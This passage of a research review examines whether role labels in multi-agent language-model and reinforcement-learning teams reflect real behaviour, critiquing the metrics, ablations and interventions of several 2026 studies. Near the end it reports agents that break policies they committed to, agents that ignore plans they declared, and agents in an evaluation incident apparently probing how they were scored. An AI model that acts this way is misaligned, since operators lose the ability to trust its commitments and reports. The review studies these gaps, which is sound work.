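The method describes each recorded turn with 30 numbers, such as how often the agent has searched so far, how often it found evidence, and how many turns remain. It then trains a network to compress these numbers into a code that predicts the agent's next action, whether the agent will find useful evidence later, and the team's final reward. Like R3DM, this links roles to what happens later, although the network receives only information from the past. K-means then sorts the codes into groups.

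A program scores each group against four prepared names: Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier and Analyst. Frequent early searches that find evidence raise a group's Researcher score, and late answers that the evidence supports raise its Verifier score. The program assigns names from the highest score down and avoids repeating a name where possible. Suppose group A scores 0.9 for Researcher, group B scores 0.8 for Researcher and 0.3 for Analyst, and every other score is lower. Group A becomes the Researcher and group B becomes the Analyst, although group B's behavior fits "Researcher" much better.

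ExRole describes its role names as "interpretations of learned behavioral clusters rather than manually specified training labels." But people chose the four names, so any cluster will end up with one that sounds sensible, and the names are therefore poor evidence that the clusters match human categories.

The names start as interpretations, but they also affect training, because ExRole puts a prepared instruction for each name into the agent's prompt in the next round. Group B's role would then come with an analyst's instructions. If the agent later behaves like an analyst, the name will have helped cause the behavior it seems to describe.

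The results are another reason not to take the role names literally. When the researchers varied the order of the roles after training, the best order put the Verifier early, the Researcher in the middle and the Analyst late, although there is little to verify at the start. Searching was also the Verifier's most common action, at 61.3 percent of its turns.

### What the induced roles add

The researchers compared ExRole with other teams on 200 questions from each of three collections. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly:

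| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExRole, shared adapter | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| ExRole, roles also linked to weights | 30.0 | 50.0 | 30.5 |
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
| Three agents without roles | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| ExRole's roles, shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |

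ExRole did clearly better on the first two collections. On HotpotQA, where the agents search all of Wikipedia, it did worse than the team without roles, and the team with random role prompts did best. The researchers treat HotpotQA as a stress test and acknowledge that role specialization alone did not overcome its difficulties.

An ablation casts doubt on how much of the lead comes from roles. The researchers retrained the team on MuSiQue in four versions, all from one seed. They removed the induced roles, or the part of training that gives each turn its own credit, or both:

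| Version | Exact answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Roles and turn credit | 30.0 |
| Turn credit only | 26.5 |
| Roles only | 29.5 |
| Neither | 29.0 |

The full version beat the version with neither by one point, or two questions out of 200. The version with neither scored nine points more than the team without roles in the main comparison. Some other difference between those two setups must account for the nine points, and it may also account for much of ExRole's lead on MuSiQue.

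### Whether linking a role to weights makes it real

ExRole comes in two versions. In one, a role consists of an instruction and a marker in the prompt. In the other, the role also adjusts the adapter, which seems to place it inside the model. No role gets weights of its own, however. An adapter processes its input $h$ through a few channels, eight per layer here, and ExRole turns each channel up or down:

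$$\text{output} = \alpha\, B\,(\gamma \odot A h)$$

$A$ and $B$ are the adapter's weights, which all roles share. $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, and $\gamma$ holds one multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5 for each channel. Suppose an adapter has two channels with values 2 and 1, and the output is their sum. Multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 give an output of 3.5, while multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 give 2.5. The multipliers depend on the preceding text as well as the role, so a role's multipliers can change from turn to turn.

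ExRole shuffled roles and speaking orders over 3,600 episodes, which also tests whether changing an agent's role changes its behavior. Behavior followed the role, with the Researcher searching on 96.6 percent of its turns, the Analyst on 85.8 percent and the Verifier on 61.3 percent. The differences between roles were 48 to 60 times as large as those between agents with the same role. This is much better evidence than a plot of clusters, and none of the StarCraft role learners has comparable evidence.

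But the intervention changed the instruction, the marker and, in the second version, the multipliers at the same time. An agent that searches more after reading a researcher's instructions may simply be following them. The two versions separated the roles about equally well, with an average distance between roles of 0.268 without multipliers and 0.265 with them. Knowing the role also helped to predict the next action by a similar amount in both. On MuSiQue, the two versions were both right or both wrong on 195 of the 200 questions.

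Linking the role to the weights therefore had no detectable effect in these measurements. The induced roles pass the test, but on the evidence so far they do so through the prompt. A direct check would be to give the Verifier the Researcher's multipliers while keeping the Verifier's instructions. If its search rate rose from 61 percent towards 97 percent, the weights would account for part of the role.

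### Agreement across runs

Neither study reports whether separate training runs produce the same roles. ExRole compared three groupings, but all used the same recordings, so the comparison tests only the clustering. Testing this properly would require training new teams, recording them, and sorting one common set of recordings with the network from each run.

Mao and Perrault trained five teams for each of four models in each game. They report that the contrast between the games holds across seeds and models, but that they checked which agent does what on only one seed. The number of eaters may well vary between seeds. With one model, the Cleanup teams averaged 106 apples with a standard deviation of 51 between seeds, and a team could score low because it has too few cleaners. Each seed also used a different version of the menu, which could change the roles. Counting the eaters and cleaners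 in each of the twenty trained Cleanup teams would take no further training.

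## Role names in language-model teams and what the agents do

The Cleanup agents learned their jobs in training. In other teams of language models, a role is only text, either written into a prompt by a person ("You are the Reviewer") or chosen by the agent as its own title. These names match human categories before the agent has done anything, because people already understand them. It is less clear whether the agent behaves as its name suggests.

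### Deleting the role instructions

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, three agents take turns working on each problem. The Planner breaks the problem down, and its prompt forbids it to compute or to state an answer. The Executor works out a solution. The Reviewer criticizes the solution and decides whether the team submits it. The same language model plays all three roles, and the team has up to six cycles. A submitted answer goes to an evaluator, a language model that has the correct solution. If the answer is wrong, the evaluator returns a hint and the team continues.

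The researchers then deleted the role instructions. All three agents got the same prompt, which told each agent that it was one of three working on the problem together and asked it to continue the work and give its current best answer. The order of turns, the shared messages, the number of calls and the evaluator stayed the same, and the third agent still decided when to submit.

The main measure, functional collapse, is the share of first cycles in which all three agents give a final answer of their own. At that point the team is three solvers in a row. The test problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with 1,600 problems for two of the models and 400 for Llama 3.3. All figures are percentages:

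| Model | All three answer, with roles | All three answer, without | Planner answers, with roles | Planner answers, without | First answer correct, with roles | First answer correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0 | 84.6 | 18.3 | 89.8 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 30.8 | 31.6 |

The role prompts clearly changed what the agents did, but they didn't improve the first submitted answer. For Gemma 4, the difference was zero, with a 95 percent interval from −1.6 to +1.5 points. For gpt-oss-120b, the team without roles scored 5 points higher, possibly because the model's answers vary between attempts and three attempts give it more chances to be right.

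Nearly all of the collapse comes from the Planner. The Executor answers with or without roles, since that is its job, and the Reviewer stated an answer in 49 to 82 percent of first cycles even with roles. So this measure of the division of labor mostly reflects whether the Planner obeys one prohibition. Deleting that prohibition while asking every agent for an answer was bound to raise the measure.

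Other evidence suggests that more than the format changed. Without roles, the numbers in the Planner's message overlapped much more with those in the Executor's, so the Executor was redoing the Planner's work. A language model judged a sample of first cycles and found no division of labor in 86 to 100 percent of those without roles. It gave that verdict to none of the cycles with roles. But the judge could probably guess which prompts a team had received, and the researchers don't base their claim on its verdicts.

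They also tried to enforce the roles by making the Planner fill in a form with no field for an answer. The judge still found no real division of labor in 7 to 19 percent of first cycles, because a Planner can do the whole calculation and leave out the last line. Between 8 and 17 percent of these runs never finished, usually because a model kept filling in the form incorrectly. Overall accuracy did not improve.

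### What the Reviewer changed

With Gemma 4, roles made the team much less likely to recover from a wrong first answer. The team without roles eventually solved 60.9 percent of the problems it had first got wrong, and the team with roles solved 22.2 percent. Final accuracy was 92.1 percent without roles and 84.6 percent with them. Both teams got 236 of the same problems wrong at first. Of these, 89 were recovered only by the team without roles and 4 only by the team with them. If each of these 93 problems were equally likely to be recovered by either team, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²². The team without roles also recovered more often in the other four combinations of model and benchmark, which included college science problems from SciBench.

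The likely reason is that the Reviewer seldom let the team submit. On problems it first got wrong, Gemma 4's team submitted 1.27 answers on average with roles and 3.20 without. More than half of the Reviewer's refusals came before the first submission, when the team had not yet received any verdict. Llama 3.3's Reviewer was stricter, and its team never submitted on 205 of the 276 problems it got wrong. Teams receive a verdict after each submission and a hint after each failure, so a team that submits less often gets less feedback.

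To test this, the researchers kept the role prompts word for word but submitted the team's answer after every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 problems, Gemma 4's recovery rate rose from 19.8 to 61.3 percent, while first answers were about as good as before. The team without roles recovered 54.9 percent of its failures on the same problems, and a paired test showed no difference between the two. This was a single run with one model, added after the planned experiments. But unlike ROMA's role plots, it is an intervention that removes one specific effect of a role and leaves the rest in place.

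The Reviewer role therefore passes the test of effect under intervention, but its effect came mainly from the power to withhold an answer. Any agent with that power and a critical disposition might have the same effect. That power can hurt a team when the evaluator knows the correct answer and can be asked repeatedly, because the team that asks most has an advantage. A strict Reviewer could be worth having where each check is expensive or unreliable.

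A second comparison is weaker evidence on whether the teams use feedback equally well. The researchers cut off each run without roles once it had received as many verdicts as the team with roles had on that problem. The difference in recovery shrank to 0.9 points in favor of roles, with an interval from −1.4 to +3.3. But if the team with roles received only one verdict, the run without roles was cut off after its first failure and could not recover, so the pair tied automatically. This happened in 507 of the 998 pairs. The program also sometimes graded an older answer than the team's final one. Correcting the grading gives the team with roles a small lead of 2.9 points, with an interval that excludes zero.

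An ablation can mislead if it removes more than the part being tested. In one version of the experiment, deleting the role prompts also deleted the evaluator's feedback. Gemma 4's team then recovered only 5.1 percent of its failures, compared with 22.2 percent with roles, and mostly repeated the same answer. This result alone would suggest that roles help a team correct itself. The researchers call a part of a team's organization "load-bearing" only if removing it reproducibly makes the team worse while the team's calls and information stay the same. This version can't show that the roles are load-bearing, because it also removed the feedback.

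### Five thousand role names

Agents can also name their own roles. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran more than 20,000 tasks with eight language models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. In the protocol that worked best, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each one reads what the others have finished, then either chooses a role and contributes or sits the task out. A team of eight produced 5,006 different role names, and a team of 64 produced 5,010. Fifty-four percent of the names occurred exactly once.

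Dochkina summarizes this with a Role Stability Index, which reportedly falls to zero when agents choose freely. The paper gives no formula for the index, but its name and use suggest that it is close to 1 if agents keep their specialties from task to task and close to 0 if they don't.

The published values make this reading doubtful. In separate experiments, where agents develop skill profiles over time and receive subtasks that suit them, the index rises from 0.750 with 4 agents to 0.906 with 64, and Dochkina takes this as a sign of stronger specialization. But the shares of unique role names in teams of those sizes are also 75 and 91 percent, and the section on freely chosen roles cites them as evidence that agents keep reinventing themselves. If the index is simply the share of unique names, a high value indicates variety rather than stability, and the same numbers have been used to support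 opposite conclusions.

A clearer index would be the share of task-to-task transitions in which an agent keeps its role. An agent that is an analyst, an analyst, an editor and then an analyst again keeps its role in one of three transitions and scores 0.33. Even this index would be unreliable when role names are freely invented, because a change from "risk analyst" to "risk assessor" counts as a new role although the work may be identical. Counting names can therefore greatly overstate the number of roles.

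The names may also just restate the task. One of Dochkina's tasks is a security review of a programming interface, and another is planning a company's move to a new security system. An agent might call itself an "interface security reviewer" in the first and a "migration planner" in the second, and anyone who had read the tasks could have predicted both names. In a sample of ten tasks, 16 agents used 115 different names for at most 160 contributions. It would be interesting to know whether the names help predict who did what within a task, once the task is known.

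Eight times as many agents produced only four more names. This is odd, because if every agent invented a role for every task, the larger team should have produced far more names over the same tasks. Dochkina doesn't say how many choices each count covers, so readers can't tell how often names recurred.

A name that occurs once is no evidence that a second agent could take up the same role, so most of the 5,006 names are better described as titles for single contributions. A few lasting jobs, such as drafting, checking and summarizing, may still recur under different names. Finding them would require grouping the agents by what they did, as MOHBA does, rather than by what they called themselves.

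Dochkina concludes that assigning fixed roles to agents is a mistake. The main evidence is that teams of 16 agents that chose their own roles in turn scored 0.875 for quality, on a scale from 0.25 to 1, while teams whose coordinator assigned the roles scored 0.767. But the agents that worked in turn could read their predecessors' finished work, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel, so better information may explain the gap. In a closer comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed roles. Another language model gave all these scores.

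### A division of labor that locks in at 0.972

A simulation from the same year, described in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite of Dochkina's ever-changing roles. For 30 rounds, 18 language-model agents lived in a simulated village. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six were unrelated. The agents discussed who should make what, and each then divided its labor among three resources. The village pooled the products and shared them out according to what each agent liked to consume. A "lock-in score" rose quickly and leveled off at 0.972 when all agents started with the same skills, and at 0.985 when each group started with a different strength. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable division of labor that no authority imposed.

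The score is a cosine, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions. It is 1 if they do and, for lists without negative numbers, 0 if they have nothing in common. The paper defines it in two ways. One definition compares an agent's skills with its preferences as a consumer, and the other compares its skills with how it divides its labor:

$$\text{lock-in}_i = \frac{\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{s}_i}{\|\mathbf{x}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{s}_i\|}$$

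Here $\mathbf{s}_i$ lists the skills of agent $i$, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ lists either its preferences or its labor.

After every round, the simulation also adds the labor an agent spent on each resource to its skill in that resource. An agent that keeps repeating the same split of labor, whatever the split, will therefore end up with skills in nearly the same proportions, and its score on the labor definition will approach 1.

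Three imaginary agents show the consequences. Each starts with a skill of 2 in every resource and wants to consume the three resources in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are their scores after 30 rounds:

| What the agent does every round | Final skills | Score with labor | Score with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only the first resource | 32, 2, 2 | 0.996 | 0.918 |
| Splits its labor evenly | 12, 12, 12 | 1.000 | 0.851 |
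| Makes the mix that it wants to consume | 20, 11, 5 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Only the first agent specializes, yet it has the lowest score on one definition and the middle score on the other. The third agent scores 0.997 on both, even though it is like a farmer who grows everything the household eats, as people do without a division of labor. A village of 18 such farmers would appear more locked in than the one that Ji and colleagues simulated.

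The skill rule can also produce the shape of the curves. Under the labor definition, the agent that makes only one resource scores 0.577 at the start, 0.927 after five rounds and 0.973 after ten, although its behavior never changes. If it starts with skills of 4, 1 and 1, as in the village with different strengths, and works only on its best resource, it scores 0.943 before the first round. One would therefore expect a faster rise to a higher level from the starting values.

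If an agent picked a random split in every round, with all splits equally likely, and its skills stayed about equal, it would average 0.84 on the labor definition. Ji and colleagues report 0.833 for villages run by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is consistent with the agents choosing at random but doesn't prove that they did.

Ji and colleagues also ran the village without the modules that give agents emotions, moral judgments and a sense of who belongs to their group. The score stayed the same for Gemini and rose slightly, from 0.971 to 0.979, for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The paper prints identical figures for those two models on several measures, so one column may be a copying error. Ji and colleagues conclude that specialization is largely native to language models. The skill rule is a simpler explanation, since it operates in every version of the village.

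The agents may still have specialized. An agent's output depends on the logarithm of its skill, so one that works on a single resource for 30 rounds makes about 3.2 times as much per unit of labor as it did at the start. The village therefore has good reason to divide its work. Showing that it did would require comparing the agents with each other, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their labor splits. The lock-in score and the specialization score that rewards waiting are each computed for one agent at a time. The lock-in score would be almost as high if all 18 agents made the same thing.

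Dochkina's results on role names don't contradict the village's results on skills. Dochkina's agents can freely choose a new title for every task, while the village's program stores each agent's past work as skill and makes repeating it more productive. The stability in the village comes at least partly from this stored skill, so it is weak evidence about whether language models settle into roles when nothing in the environment rewards them for it.

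### What agents declare and what they do

A role name, like a plan or a promise, implies something about what an agent will do next. Several studies compare such declarations with behavior, mostly in single agents. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents to commit to following a policy and then put them under pressure to break it. Another language model rated each commitment from 1 to 5. Every commitment scored at least 4, but GLM's agents broke the policy in 6.2 percent of runs, DeepSeek's in 5.5 percent and Gemma's in 2.9 percent.

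These gaps are small, but the declarations did not predict which agents would comply. Agents that later broke the policy had committed to it as firmly, by this rating, as those that kept it. The 6.2 percent violation rate leaves about 0.34 bits of uncertainty about whether a GLM agent will comply, and the rating category doesn't reduce that uncertainty because it never varies. An operator who checked only the commitments would have passed every agent. The researchers suggest that more specific questions, such as asking the agent to recall the policy for a particular situation, might separate the agents better, but they didn't test this.

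A declaration can also be false because the agent has no way to carry it out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies replies that rely on abilities an agent lacks, such as a promise to act later when the agent will no longer be running. Role names can be false in the same way. An agent called "Monitor" that runs only when somebody sends it a message can't monitor anything, however well it understands the role. The agent's text may be consistent with its role, so someone has to check how the system is set up to find the problem.

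*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the mismatch between declared plans and what agents do the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". The paper notes that most evaluations check only whether a task succeeded, which can hide the gap because an agent can succeed while ignoring its plan. One comparison gives the same plan to both a program built for that type of plan and a general one that simply picks the next action. If both do equally well, the declared type of plan isn't contributing much.

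*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel, Jabbarvand and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, uses plans that people supply. It analyzes 21,120 recordings of a programming agent that repairs software, covering four language models and eight variations of the plan. Giving the agent the standard plan improved its repairs, and regular reminders of the plan reduced violations. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. Without a plan, they fell back on routines learned in training, which were often incomplete. An agent that follows a sensible sequence of steps may therefore be replaying a habit, much as a blind Medivac replays its schedule, and runs with altered plans are needed to determine whether the written plan makes a difference.

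Agents can also change their minds about a role after hearing from each other. In one of Dochkina's protocols, all agents announce a role at once, read the other announcements and then decide. This protocol scored 0.510 in a pilot with eight agents, while one in which agents took turns scored 0.724. Dochkina suggests that announced intentions are less useful than finished work because they may change. The two cars that both announce they will wait have the same problem. The scores fit this explanation, but they don't measure how often an agent's final role differed from the one it had announced.

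Investigators face a similar problem when they infer a motive from what agents wrote. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers working with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, inferred that the agents in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation was scored. The researchers relied largely on transcripts of the agents' reasoning and messages, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed.
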